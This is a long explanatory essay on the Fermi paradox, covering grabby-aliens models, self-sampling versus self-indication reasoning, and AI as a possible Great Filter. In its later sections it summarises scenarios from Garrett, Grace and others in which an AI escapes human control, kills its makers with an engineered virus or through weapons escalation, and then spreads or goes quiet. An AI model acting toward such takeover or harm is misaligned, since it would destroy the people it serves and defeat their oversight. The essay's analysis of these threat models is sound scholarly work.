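The figure of 10,000 comes from the model's estimate that only about one in 10,000 galaxies like ours has produced a grabby civilisation so far. If each of those 10,000 galaxies has also had one quiet civilisation, about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations has turned grabby. If grabby civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the model requires eight times as many of them to have arisen, which lowers the figure to about 1,250.

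The other two rows assume that a quiet civilisation lasts a million years. If it lasts only 10,000, the required R is 100 times higher. Beacons that keep working after their builders die would make detection more likely.

The model quantifies the trade-off behind the Great Filter. If humanity has a one in ten chance of becoming grabby and is typical in this respect, our galaxy should have had about 0.001 other quiet civilisations in its whole history. The search for signals is likely to succeed soon only if civilisations like ours almost never expand.

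### Kipping's simpler model

Kipping wanted a version with fewer assumptions to dispute. His 2026 model has no hard steps and does not require the expansion to be visible. It has three inputs: the rate λ at which expansions start in each galaxy, their speed u, and the earliest date at which one can start. The share of galaxies that an expansion has reached is

f = 1 − exp(−X)

X is the average number of expansions that would have taken over a given galaxy by now, and it has two terms. One counts those that start in the galaxy itself, and the other counts those that arrive from elsewhere. If the universe were not expanding, X would be

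X = λT + (π/3) × n<sub>G</sub> × λ × u<sup>3</sup> × T<sup>4</sup>

where T is the time since the earliest start and n<sub>G</sub> is the number of galaxies per unit of volume. The second term grows as T<sup>4</sup> because the volume each expansion covers grows as the cube of time, while the number of expansions under way grows in proportion to time.

If expansion proceeds at a tenth of light speed and began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, T is 9.3 billion years and the oldest expansions have travelled 930 million light-years. With Kipping's figure for the density of galaxies, the second term is about 240,000 times the first. Half of all galaxies are taken when X is 0.69, which requires an origin in only one galaxy in 350,000. The real universe is easier to fill, because galaxies were closer together in the past and early expansions reached more of them. Kipping's full calculation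 gives one galaxy in a million.

| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Universe half full if one origin per |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 galaxies |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 million galaxies |
| Near light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion galaxies |

The later start is Kipping's cautious date, based on the old planets of Kepler-444. The earlier one rests on the assumption that suitable planets existed almost from the beginning, and allows only for the 4.5 billion years that evolution took on Earth.

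Expanding civilisations would fill about half the universe only if they arose at a fairly precise rate. Ten times that rate would fill 99.9% of it, and a tenth would fill only 7%. If such expansions are possible at all, then either they must be extraordinarily rare or they have already occupied almost every galaxy and we live in one of the few left.

The universe could be nearly full even though our surroundings are empty, because observers like us could only find themselves in a gap. Whether we should be surprised to be in one depends on how we weigh hypotheses that predict different numbers of observers. Kipping's model shows how low λ must be to leave most galaxies empty, but not its actual value. Olson and Hanson's group tried to estimate the birth rate itself.

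### Testing the assumptions

Hanson and colleagues' main evidence for grabby civilisations is that they would explain why we are early. Whether we are early depends heavily on the hard steps, which Mills and colleagues reject, and on planets staying habitable for a very long time. Olson assumed that planets produce advanced life only between 4.5 and 6 billion years after they form. In his basic model, without expansion, the average arrival date is 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang, with a standard deviation of 5.3 billion. Our date of 13.8 billion is then ordinary and needs no deadline to explain it. Someone who rejects the hard steps can still accept the deadline mechanism, which works without them in Kipping's model, but has much less reason to think that grabby civilisations exist.

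Another problem with using our date as a sample is that humanity is not grabby and may never be. Hanson and colleagues reply that our date can indicate when grabby civilisations begin whether or not we become one. They compare this to someone on a strange planet estimating its gravity from how high they think they could jump, even if they never jump.

This partly answers the objection, but the method also assumes that many grabby civilisations exist and that our date is a sample of theirs. The 40–50% is therefore an estimate of how full the universe is if they exist, not evidence that they do. The result is also sensitive to our place in the order. In the scenarios behind the earlier table, assuming that humanity arrived two standard deviations late, rather than at the average date, raises Olson's birth rate about 30-fold at half light speed. He notes that his method relies on the Self-Sampling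 Assumption, the rule that we should reason as if we were drawn at random from a chosen class of observers.

Assuming that all civilisations expand at the same speed is a simplification, which Olson defends on the ground that advanced civilisations would all run into the same limits of technology. If speeds differ, the fastest civilisations matter most. One expanding at half light speed fills as much space in a given time as 125,000 expanding at a hundredth of light speed. Slow civilisations common enough to compete would be visible from almost everywhere, so the fact that we see none is evidence against them.

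Ivliev questions whether an expansion must be visible. If machines can spread without changing how a galaxy looks, we can infer little about their speed from our empty sky. He accepts that the model would still limit the number of such civilisations in a given volume. Hanson and colleagues concede the point about speed, but reply that the deadline still holds as long as we would notice being inside a grabby region. They add that subtle changes might leave large circular borders across the sky, which astronomers could look for.

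The deadline depends more on the assumption that no new observers like us arise inside a region once an expanding civilisation has taken it. Hanson and colleagues allow that new civilisations might arise there, but leave them out of the count because they would see that they were in such a region, whereas we see an untouched galaxy. But if the expansion is hard to see and also spares planets with life, we could be living inside such a region without knowing it, and the date we appeared would not be evidence of a deadline. Hanson and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, as they do the zoo hypothesis. Olson gives a reason to doubt it: civilisations expanding for resources would try to use all the matter they could reach. That reason is weaker for machines with modest needs.

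Finally, the models assume that expansion is permanent. Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, calls it an ad hoc assumption that a civilisation once dedicated to expansion will remain so forever. He argues that without it, a stable population of expanding civilisations could exist in our own galaxy. Hanson and colleagues reply that a spread which halts or reverses in some places rarely stops everywhere unless its parts coordinate, which would be very hard over such distances. This is a good reason to expect the frontier to keep moving, but a weaker one to expect every region behind it to stay occupied for billions of years. If settlers died out and left habitable planets behind, new observers could evolve there long after the supposed deadline and might find no trace of the earlier occupation.

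## What our own existence tells us

The silence is consistent with an early or a late filter, and with expanding civilisations having filled almost none of the universe or almost all of it. Our own existence is further evidence on both questions, but researchers disagree about how to use it.

Every observer lives on a planet that produced observers, however rare such planets are, so we cannot simply treat the Earth as a random planet. If we did pick a planet at random and found a civilisation there, it would be excellent evidence that civilisations are common. The find would be 100 million times as likely if one planet in ten has a civilisation as if one in a billion does.

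### Two rules for observers

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from the actual observers in a chosen reference class, so a hypothesis gains weight if it puts a larger share of that class in your situation. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you weight each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers like you that it predicts.

In a simple model with a million suitable planets, if the filter is early, one planet reaches our stage and its civilisation survives to expand. If the filter is late, 1,000 planets reach our stage but only one civilisation survives to expand. Both hypotheses predict one expansion, so the silence does not favour either, and we start with even odds.

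| Rule | Early filter | Late filter | Odds for the late filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA: number of civilisations like ours | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| SSA, counting only observers at our stage: share like us | all | all | even |
| SSA, adding the survivors' descendants | 1 in 1,000,001 | 1 in 1,001 | about 999 to 1 |
| SSA, adding intelligent animals instead | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 11 | about 909 to 1 |

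The third row assumes that the surviving civilisation has a million descendants for every person at our stage. The fourth assumes that 10,000 of the planets have intelligent animals, and that each of those planets has as many observers as a civilisation like ours. SSA can therefore give no shift or nearly the same shift as SIA, depending on the reference class, and SSA does not determine which class is right.

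In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, Olson (2020) explains how SSA and SIA differ on what could have happened instead. Under SSA, you could have been another member of the class, whereas under SIA you could have failed to exist, and 1,000 civilisations gave you more chances to exist than one did. SIA therefore gives the same odds as finding a civilisation on a randomly chosen planet, although its supporters need not claim that anyone chose the Earth at random.

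Under a third rule, full non-indexical conditioning, you treat all your memories as evidence and consider how likely it is that anyone would have exactly those memories. It usually agrees with SIA, because more people like you means more chances of an exact match. Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, points out that the rule works only if you have no exact duplicates, yet it favours universes so large that you almost certainly do.

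### Grace's argument for a late filter

Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued from SIA that much of the filter probably lies ahead of us:

1. Almost no planets produce an expanding civilisation, or we would see one.
2. So if the early filter is weak, the late filter must be strong.
3. The weaker the early filter, the more civilisations reach our stage.
4. We should give hypotheses more weight in proportion to the number of observers like us (SIA).
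5. So we should give more weight to a weak early filter and a strong late one.

The shift can outweigh almost any initial confidence. In an example that Xu quotes, Grace starts with a one in a billion chance that half the filter, counted in powers of ten, is ahead of us, and otherwise assumes that at most a factor of ten is. Hanson estimates that one star in 10<sup>22</sup> produces a visible expansion. On that estimate, one star in 10<sup>11</sup> reaches our stage if half the filter is ahead, and one in 10<sup>21</sup> does if only a factor of ten is. The first hypothesis implies 10 billion times as many civilisations like ours, so the odds become 10 to 1 in its favour.

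According to Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, the self-indication assumption (SIA) favours civilisations appearing at roughly the highest rate that does not make the silence too unlikely. If they were much more common, we would notice the ones nearby. Hanson accepted Grace's argument in *Very Bad News*, writing that he had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity and was far more eager to improve our refuges.

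*SIA won't doom you* objects that the argument leaves out what we know about time. If 1,000 civilisations had all reached our stage in the last few thousand years, none could have crossed the galaxy yet, so the silence would not require a late filter. SIA boosts this hypothesis as much as it boosts a late filter with 1,000 civilisations. This is an exception to step 2, but not a very plausible one, because such close timing would need a galaxy-wide delay that ended suddenly.

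### Whether to accept SIA

Step 4 is more controversial. In a thought experiment by Bostrom, physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one predicting a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" who uses SIA tells them not to bother with an experiment, because the larger universe is already a trillion times as likely. Even if they ran an experiment with a one in a million chance of error and it favoured the smaller universe, the philosopher would still consider the larger one a million times as likely.

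Favouring universes with more observers like us is harder if some of the candidates are infinite. An infinite universe would outweigh every finite one, and all infinite universes with any observers like us would have infinitely many, so counting observers couldn't rank them. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, avoid this by comparing the number of observers per unit of volume.

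SSA also has awkward results. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under SIA, you start at 100 to 1 for tails and return to even odds once you learn this. Under SSA, you start at even odds and end at 100 to 1 for heads, because only 1% of the 1,000 people would be in those rooms.

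The same reasoning produces the Doomsday Argument, in which our early place in human history is evidence that few people will come after us. SIA cancels that argument, since the number of people alive so far is the same whether humanity's future is short or long. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* examines why SIA does not also cancel the Great Filter version. The reason, shown in the first table, is that the number of civilisations at our stage depends on where the filter is.

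### Counting simulated observers

Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, objects that Grace's argument counts only observers who evolved naturally. A civilisation that filled many galaxies might also simulate people like us on its computers. If it spent even a small share of its resources on this, simulated observers could greatly outnumber evolved ones.

Xu supposes that such a civilisation would produce a trillion times as many observers like us per galaxy as would exist under a late filter. SIA then favours expansion with simulations by a trillion to one. Even if we put the chance that such simulations are possible and their inhabitants conscious at one in a million, the odds would still be a million to one. Someone who accepts SIA should therefore conclude that we live in a simulation, and that civilisations outside it expand often enough to use most of the available resources.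 SIA would then give no strong reason to expect a late filter outside the simulation.

Xu does not endorse SIA, but argues that anyone who uses its huge ratios to support a late filter has no good reason to ignore the still larger ratios in favour of simulations. Living in a simulation would not necessarily be reassuring, because ours might be short-lived. If we assume that we are not simulated, SIA again favours a late filter.

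### Forecasts from SIA

Olson used the self-indication assumption (SIA) to predict how many expanding civilisations we should be able to see. He weighted each possible rate of origin by the number of observers like us who would arise today in empty space. Very low rates get little weight because few civilisations arise at all, and very high rates get little because expanding civilisations leave little space empty. The weighting narrows the rate to a range of about three powers of ten, however uncertain it was beforehand.

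If civilisations expand at a fraction v of light speed, a perfect search of the whole sky should find an average of 1/v<sup>3</sup> − 1 of them and have a 1 − v<sup>3</sup> chance of finding at least one. The table compares these results with his earlier SSA estimates, for which he assumed that humanity arrived at the average date.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Average number visible, SSA | Average number visible, SIA | Chance of at least one, SIA |
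|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 999 | 99.9% |
| 30% | 2.1 | 36 | 97% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 7 | 88% |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.37 | 27% |

Even if a perfect search found none, SIA would predict that expansion at half light speed eventually fills about 95% of the universe. At a tenth of light speed, about 86% would stay empty forever. Olson considers SIA the weakest part of his argument. He finds it suspicious that the predictions for what we can see hardly depend on the history of the universe or on our initial uncertainty.

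Olson and Ord applied the same model to humanity's prospects. Let γ set the rate at which civilisations reach our stage, and let L again be their chance of expanding. The number of observers like us is proportional to

γ × e<sup>−γLv³s</sup>

where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. If every power of ten for γ is equally likely beforehand, adding up the results for all values of γ gives a total proportional to 1/(L × v<sup>3</sup>). SIA therefore divides the prior probability of each value of L by L, and that of each speed by v<sup>3</sup>. Someone who began with even odds between L = 10% and L = 0.1% would end at 100 to 1 for the lower value.

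A low L need not mean extinction, because civilisations may survive and choose not to expand. But Olson and Ord show that if expansion depends on several independent chances, such as surviving long enough and then choosing to expand, SIA lowers our estimate of each, including survival.

The effect on speed is stronger. If expansion at 10% and at 90% of light speed start out equally likely, the odds become 729 to 1 in favour of the slower speed. Olson and Ord therefore predict that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send probes at 20% of light speed, will run into frustrating difficulties. If much faster travel proved practical, that would count against their whole model, including its pessimistic conclusion about L.

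Failing to find other civilisations weakens this prediction, though, because SIA favours slow expansion partly by implying that expanding civilisations are numerous, and we would expect to see them. By Olson and Ord's formula, a failed search that should have detected 1% of the visible civilisations cuts the odds from 729:1 to 67:1. If it should have detected half, the odds fall below 2:1. Olson and Ord leave open what share existing surveys would have detected, so the prediction about Starshot may already be weak. No search changes the weighting of L, which returns to its original value only if humanity begins to expand.

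### The same model under different rules

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Cook, 2022) applies both rules to one model of expanding civilisations. It varies eight quantities, including the number and difficulty of hard steps, how long planets can stay habitable, and the share of civilisations that become grabby. The evidence it uses is when humanity appeared, how far into the Earth's habitable lifetime that was, and the absence of grabby civilisations. The table gives the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

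| Starting view of how easily civilisations arise | SIA | SSA, only civilisations that have not become grabby | SSA, all observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | under 0.1% | 64% | 68% |
| Balanced | under 0.1% | 85% | 89% |
| Pessimistic | under 0.1% | 92% | 95% |

The choice of rule affects the result much more than the starting view does. SSA raised the optimistic view's chance that we are alone from 20% to 64% or more.

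This contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly used SSA when they treated our date as a sample of the dates when grabby civilisations begin. Cook argues that they switched reference classes. They estimated the number of hard steps by comparing us with observers on planets that stay habitable about as long as the Earth, but judged our date against all civilisations. We are not especially early if we compare ourselves only with observers on such planets throughout. If we use all civilisations instead, SSA favours few hard steps and short-lived planets, which explain our date without a deadline.

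Cook's result depends on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If we were certain that they can, SSA would favour grabby civilisations. Cook also conceded to Hanson that he had neglected biological reasons to expect many hard steps when he chose his starting assumptions.

Cook prefers not to choose between SSA and SIA, and asks how to act instead of what to believe. In anthropic decision theory, which Stuart Armstrong proposed, you choose as if you were deciding for everyone in your exact situation. The right choice then depends on your ethics. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare should act as if other grabby civilisations almost certainly lie within humanity's future reach, while someone who wants to maximise average welfare should usually act as if there are none.

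### How full the universe should be

Kipping applied both rules to his simpler model. Under SSA, if our only evidence is that we exist in an empty region, we can infer almost nothing about how much of the universe expanding civilisations have filled, because observers like us arise only in empty regions, however much is filled.

For SIA, he assumed that observers like us arise in proportion to λ, the rate at which expansions start. The share of space still empty is e<sup>−kλ</sup>, where k is fixed by the speed and duration of expansion, so the number of observers is proportional to

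λ × e<sup>−kλ</sup>

The number of observers is greatest when kλ = 1, which leaves e<sup>−1</sup>, or 37%, of space empty. A tenth of that rate would produce about a quarter as many observers, and ten times that rate would produce about 1/800 as many.

The 63% leaves out how likely each rate was to begin with, so it is not a forecast of how full the universe is. If every power of ten for λ were equally likely to begin with, the weighting would make every share of the universe being filled, from 0% to 100%, equally probable, with an average of 50%.

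Kipping describes the weighting as heuristic. It takes the present date as given, whereas a full calculation would count observers, or moments of experience, over all of time. That calculation would need the history of star formation, the lifetimes of stars, the time evolution takes and how long civilisations last, all of which his model omits. A rough extension of the model favours high rates, with many civilisations arising shortly before expansion fills the universe.

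He also argues that SIA somewhat supports the idea of destructive expansion. If nothing suppressed observers, SIA would predict a crowded universe, which seems to conflict with the silence. But he acknowledges that a late filter could also explain the silence.

### What does not depend on the rule

Evidence that past steps were easy makes a late filter more likely under either rule, but by different amounts. In the earlier Mars example, finding independent microbes raised the chance of a filter ahead from 20% to 33%. If a late filter would allow 1,000 times as many civilisations to reach our stage, someone using SIA would put that chance at 99.6% before the discovery and 99.8% after it.

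The rule also makes little difference to what we should expect soon. Even under SIA, Cook finds a negligible chance that a grabby civilisation will reach us or become visible within the next 1,000 years.

The case for a general increase in the risk ahead is weaker. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, found that SIA and full non-indexical conditioning reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while SSA sometimes gives different results. She argued in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* that we should therefore raise our estimate before settling which rule is right. But SSA gives no increase if we count only observers at our stage, and SIA's increase may disappear if we count simulations.

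Our estimate of whether we are alone depends on which rule we use to reason from our own existence. The self-indication assumption (SIA) already predicts expanding civilisations. Finding advanced life around red dwarfs would make them more likely under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which would narrow the disagreement between the two rules.

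## Artificial intelligence as the Great Filter

Several writers have proposed artificial intelligence (AI) as the kind of late filter Bostrom had in mind, a technology that almost every civilisation discovers and few survive. Whether AI could explain the silence depends on what it does after destroying or replacing its makers. A machine successor is an artificial system that continues to operate after its makers have died out, merged with it or lost control. If it spreads from star to star, it is an expanding civilisation, just as its makers would have been.

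| Outcome | Does life's expansion end? | Could we see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| AI destroys its makers and then stops | Yes, nobody is left to expand | Hardly, apart from ruins |
| AI destroys its makers and spreads | No, machines expand in their place | Yes, unless the machines are quiet |
| AI takes over peacefully and stays local | Yes, for as long as it stays | Only if it is nearby or uses a lot of energy |
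| AI takes over peacefully and spreads | No, machines expand, perhaps with their makers | Yes, unless the machines are quiet |

AI helps to explain the Fermi paradox only if it doesn't spread visibly. An AI that killed its makers and then settled the galaxy would fill it with technology that we should be able to see, and we have found none.

### Garrett's argument

The best-known version of the proposal comes from a radio astronomer, Michael Garrett. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, reasons roughly as follows:

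1. Other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way, and each develops AI early in its technological history.
2. AI improves faster than its makers learn to control it.
3. Uncontrolled AI ends the civilisation, either through war or through a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than its makers.
4. A civilisation living on several planets could survive this, but settling other planets takes longer than building dangerous AI.
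5. So almost all technical civilisations last only 100 to 200 years.

Garrett openly assumes premise 1 and gives reasons for the next three. He expects regulation to lag because countries have different priorities, some will break any agreement, and AI researchers are too numerous and scattered to supervise. For premise 3, he describes two routes to disaster. In one, rival groups put AI in charge of weapons, and it could act so fast that a conflict escalates into nuclear war. In the other, a superintelligence may come to see its makers as a nuisance because they use energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus. He doubts that merging with machines would save a civilisation, since biological bodies need complicated upkeep and would offer a superintelligence little in return.

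He supports premise 4 by arguing that AI depends mainly on data and computing power, whereas energy and materials limit space travel. A self-sustaining settlement on another planet might take many decades or even centuries. Several separate settlements would let a species test AI on one world and learn from a failure there.

All these reasons come from our own experience. Garrett thinks other civilisations will probably misjudge AI, as we may, but humanity is his only example, and we don't yet know how it will fare.

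He then puts the short lifetime into the Drake equation. He takes the three astronomical factors to multiply to about 0.1 a year, and the fractions for life, intelligence and technology to multiply to another 0.1. That gives

N ≈ 0.01 × L

so a lifetime L of 100 to 200 years means only one or two communicating civilisations in the galaxy at a time. Garrett finds this consistent with the failure of radio searches.

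Garrett's assumed lifetime of 100 to 200 years is consistent with the null results of searches so far, but so are much longer lifetimes. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, his other values in the Drake equation would give 100 of them at a time, and the searches could easily have missed them all. Garrett also notes that biologists often prefer far lower values for the equation's last three fractions. If those multiplied to one in a million, there would be only about one civilisation at a time even if each lasted ten million years. The null results therefore do not confirm the short lifetime he assumes.

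His figures also imply that AI would have to stop nearly every civilisation from expanding. At one new civilisation every century, 50 million would have arisen over five billion years. For an even chance that none expanded, AI would have to stop all but about one in 72 million.

### AI and settlement in 2026

Garrett's argument depends on how quickly AI develops compared with space settlement. In 2024 he thought superintelligence might be only a few decades away. In *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), he suggested that AI could match human abilities before 2030.

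Recent plans for space industry complicate the comparison. Ivliev describes Terafab, a chip factory in Texas that SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced in March 2026. The companies aim to produce a terawatt of AI computing capacity a year, about 50 times what the world was then producing, and to put roughly 80% of it in orbit. In June SpaceX presented a data-centre satellite with about 120 kilowatts for its computers, ahead of an application to launch up to a million such satellites. The company's long-term plans include making solar panels and radiators on the Moon and launching satellites from there with an electromagnetic catapult.

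Ivliev warns that these are commercial ambitions, which depend on chip supply, launches, regulators and cost. They also do not show how fast AI itself is improving. But if they succeed, computing and some manufacturing may move into space well before people build a self-sustaining settlement there. That would support Garrett's claim that people will not settle other planets in time. An AI that escaped control could also spread more easily if it already had an industry in space.

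### The visible-successor objection

Garrett acknowledges that machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. He takes the absence of civilisations spanning many stars as further evidence of a filter. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that even if the window of 100 to 200 years applies to biological civilisations, the machines that replace them should then become visible to us.

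The objection affects Garrett's two routes to extinction differently. A nuclear war could destroy an AI along with its makers. But a superintelligence that released a virus would survive, and Garrett doesn't explain why it would then disappear, as he must to conclude that biological and machine civilisations both come to an end.

Hanson had already made the general point that the disaster ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible", a remark quoted in the blog post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). The post adds that the more confident we are that many civilisations have reached our stage and then failed, the less likely it is that they commonly fail by producing AI that spreads.

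Naudé (2023) argues in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* that any advanced extraterrestrial civilisation we meet will probably be an AI. If so, the absence of visitors, Hart's Fact A, mainly means that no machines have come.

### Grace's argument about AI risk

Grace developed the objection in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. She considers an AI that rapidly becomes powerful, escapes human control and reshapes the reachable universe to suit its goals. If that happens here, our star will have passed the entire Great Filter, since the AI's spread would itself be a lasting expansion. Nobody else within range can have reached the same point, or we would see the results. In that case, the whole filter would have to lie behind us.

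The silence is evidence of a large filter, some of which may lie ahead, so it makes a future in which we produce a spreading AI less likely. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, makes that future much less likely still, because there can be very few civilisations at our stage if they usually produce such an AI, but many if they usually fail in some less visible way.

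To illustrate how large the difference can be, suppose spreading takeovers are equally likely to be "common", happening to one civilisation in ten at our stage, or "rare", happening to one in 100,000. Suppose also, independently, that there are two equally likely cases for the rest of the galaxy: either no other civilisation has reached our stage, or 1,000 did so long ago. The calculation ignores every other way of expanding.

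| Evidence and rule | Chance that spreading takeovers are common | Chance of one here |
|---|---|---|
| Before considering the silence | 50% | 5% |
| With the silence | 33% | 3.3% |
| With the silence and SIA | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| With the silence, if we are certainly the only civilisation to get this far | 50% | 5% |

The silence alone lowers the estimated risk by only a third, because we may be the only civilisation to have got this far. The self-indication assumption (SIA) nearly rules that out, since it gives a galaxy with 1,001 civilisations like ours 1,001 times the weight of a galaxy with one.

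The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) gives opposite answers depending on the reference class. If the class includes AIs, a future full of them would make us extremely unusual observers, so we should not expect such a future. If it excludes AIs, the Doomsday Argument makes an early end to humanity more likely, including an end caused by AI.

Grace's argument concerns only AI that spreads, although the title of her post is broader. SIA still favours a late filter, which could be an AI that kills its makers but never spreads. Her argument is therefore compatible with her thesis, which found that SIA raises the overall estimated risk of human extinction. Someone who accepts SIA should worry more about extinction but attribute less of the risk to an AI that would fill the galaxy. If simulated observers count too, as Xu argues, neither conclusion is secure.

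### A likely danger that is not the filter

The last row of the table matters most for anyone using the silence to judge the danger from AI. If life almost never gets as far as we have, there have been no other takeovers to see, and the silence is no evidence about what AI will do here. Someone could put the chance of a takeover on Earth at 90% and still expect an empty sky. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* concedes that a planet might have a one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of producing intelligent life, while intelligent life has only a one in ten chance of getting through the development of AI safely.

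A commenter on the post replied that people at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, had always thought unfriendly AI makes the silence harder to explain, and so had not offered it as an explanation.

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, another blog post, reaches a more reassuring conclusion. It starts from the Copernican principle that our situation is probably typical, and argues that unless we are unique, something must limit every civilisation before it grows by another five to seven powers of ten. That limit may be self-destruction, but it cannot be an AI whose use of resources keeps growing, so the post finds no good reason to worry about AI of that kind. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that we are not unique. Sandberg and colleagues' model gave a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy even before they used the silence as evidence,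 so a reader who accepts that figure should be only partly reassured.

Miller (2019), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, calls the Great Filter and unfriendly AI anti-correlated risks. He models a case in which we are in danger from at most one of them but find evidence for both, and concludes that convincing evidence for both should possibly leave us more optimistic than convincing evidence for one. If at most one danger is real, at least one body of evidence must be misleading, which is a reason to trust both less. The result applies only to AI that would spread visibly, because an AI that destroys its makers and does not spread could itself be the filter.

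### Why an AI might not spread

Defenders of AI as a filter need a reason why machines that defeat their makers usually go no further.

The machines may lack lasting goals beyond their own planetary system. A commenter on the same post gives the example of wireheading, in which a system obtains its reward signal directly and has no further use for the outside world. Such a system might need very little. But a civilisation may build millions of AI systems, and a single one with wider aims could start an expansion. Capable machines might also have other reasons to stay at home or avoid notice.

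An AI might also depend on its makers' industry, so if it killed them before it could run the power stations, mines and chip factories itself, it would soon fail too. This scenario fits an accident or a system with limited foresight better than a superintelligence, which could wait until it no longer needed help. Garrett himself finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence needing its makers.

Another commenter suggests a stronger version, in which the smallest industry able to sustain advanced technology is too large to fit into any starship. That limit would affect every civilisation, so it could satisfy the universality requirement. But it would stop biological settlers just as well, so the filter would be the difficulty of interstellar travel, and AI would add nothing to the explanation.

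Finally, an AI could destroy itself, either in the war that kills its makers or in a later conflict between machines. Garrett's nuclear war scenario is an example, and it explains the silence better than his other route. But the destruction would have to be nearly complete almost every time, because if survivors rebuilt, even after 10,000 years, their descendants could try again.

Another reply is that the machines do spread, but so close to the speed of light that nobody sees them coming. As in Olson's model, this explains why we see no approaching wave, but not why none has reached us in the billions of years during which one could have started. Explaining that also requires civilisations to be so rare that no wave has yet reached our region.

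Garrett's 2025 paper proposes an alternative to self-destruction. He now suggests that machine civilisations may be common and long-lived but change their technology so quickly that we could recognise it for only a few decades. On this account, AI makes civilisations hard to detect without ending them.

### Depopulation and idle machines

In the preprint *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes that civilisations die out because they have too few children, and that their machines then stop. The average number of children per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, close to the level of about 2.1 that keeps a population steady. Dougan expects the average to level off near 1.35, which in his model leaves ten million people in 2549 and 10,000 in 3002.

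He thinks other species would follow the same course. He argues that any species that builds a civilisation will have few predators and will probably reduce infant deaths, invent contraception and become comfortable enough for other pursuits to compete with raising young.

Dougan points out that no advanced economy has reversed a falling birth rate. But extinction would require birth rates to stay low in every group for centuries. If one person in 1,000 today belonged to a group that kept an average of 2.5 children per woman, those roughly eight million people would have about 1.5 billion descendants after 30 generations, or some 900 years. For low birth rates to be the Great Filter, every such group in almost every civilisation would have to give up its larger families.

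Machines raise a further difficulty, since a shrinking population would have good reason to build them and they could expand in its place. Dougan answers that machines "will not become conscious, otherwise we would see them colonising the universe", and that they will remain tools and stop working when their owners are gone.

Even if conscious machines were certain to expand, we could learn something from their absence only if other civilisations had lasted long enough to build them. If we are the first to get this far, we would see no machines whether or not machines can become conscious. Dougan believes the filter lies ahead of us, so he assumes that others got this far, but we cannot infer that from the silence.

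Expansion does not require consciousness either. Garrett cites the historian Yuval Harari's warning about superintelligent entities that are not conscious, and Tipler's design for a self-replicating probe does not depend on the probe having experiences. If such probes are possible without consciousness, their absence is evidence that nobody launched them or that they failed, but not evidence about whether machines can be conscious.

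## Machine successors that stay quiet

Dougan expects machines to stop working once their owners are gone. If they usually keep working, most of the old intelligence in the galaxy should be artificial. This is the postbiological hypothesis, and several writers have used it to explain why we have not detected other civilisations.

### Why old intelligence may be artificial

Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, defines a postbiological universe as one in which most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood. Dick, a historian of science, argues from three premises:

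1. The oldest civilisations elsewhere are billions of years old.
2. A technological civilisation lasts more than 100 years, and probably far longer.
3. In the long run, cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and produces minds beyond any biological one.

For premise 1, Dick allows about five billion years for intelligence to evolve, as on Earth, and concludes that it could have appeared in our galaxy four to five billion years ago. Premise 2 is less secure, because humanity is the only example and has had radio for little more than a century. Dick cites an estimate that an impact serious enough to bring down civilisation happens about every 300,000 years, but thinks that a self-sufficient settlement in space could survive one. Premise 3 requires only a few thousand years of cultural change, although he admits that researchers barely understand how culture evolves even on Earth.

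The astronomer Seth Shostak, whom Dick lists among earlier writers on the idea, based his argument on timescales. The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio make a recent version of this argument in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. Human technological civilisation is at most a few thousand years old, and machines may overtake us within a century or two. The machines could then last for billions of years, so we would be very unlikely to find another civilisation during its brief biological phase.

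Machine civilisations could outnumber biological ones even if most machines fail. Suppose that civilisations have arisen at a steady rate for billions of years, that each has a biological phase of 1,000 years, and that one in 1,000 leaves machines that last a billion years. Machine civilisations would now outnumber biological ones by 1,000 to 1. Biological civilisations would be the majority only if fewer than one in a million left such machines.

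If the hypothesis is right, astronomers may be searching in the wrong places. Dick (2006) notes in *The Postbiological Universe* that search programmes typically assume biological intelligence. Machines need neither liquid water nor air, and Rees and Livio suggest that they might prefer deep space, where the lack of gravity makes it easier to build large structures.

The hypothesis that machines replace their makers does not explain the silence, since the machines could spread just as visibly. Dick offers the postbiological universe as a solution to the paradox because the psychology of biological beings would no longer govern behaviour there. But we would still need a reason why nearly all machines stay at home or avoid notice.

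### Moving somewhere colder

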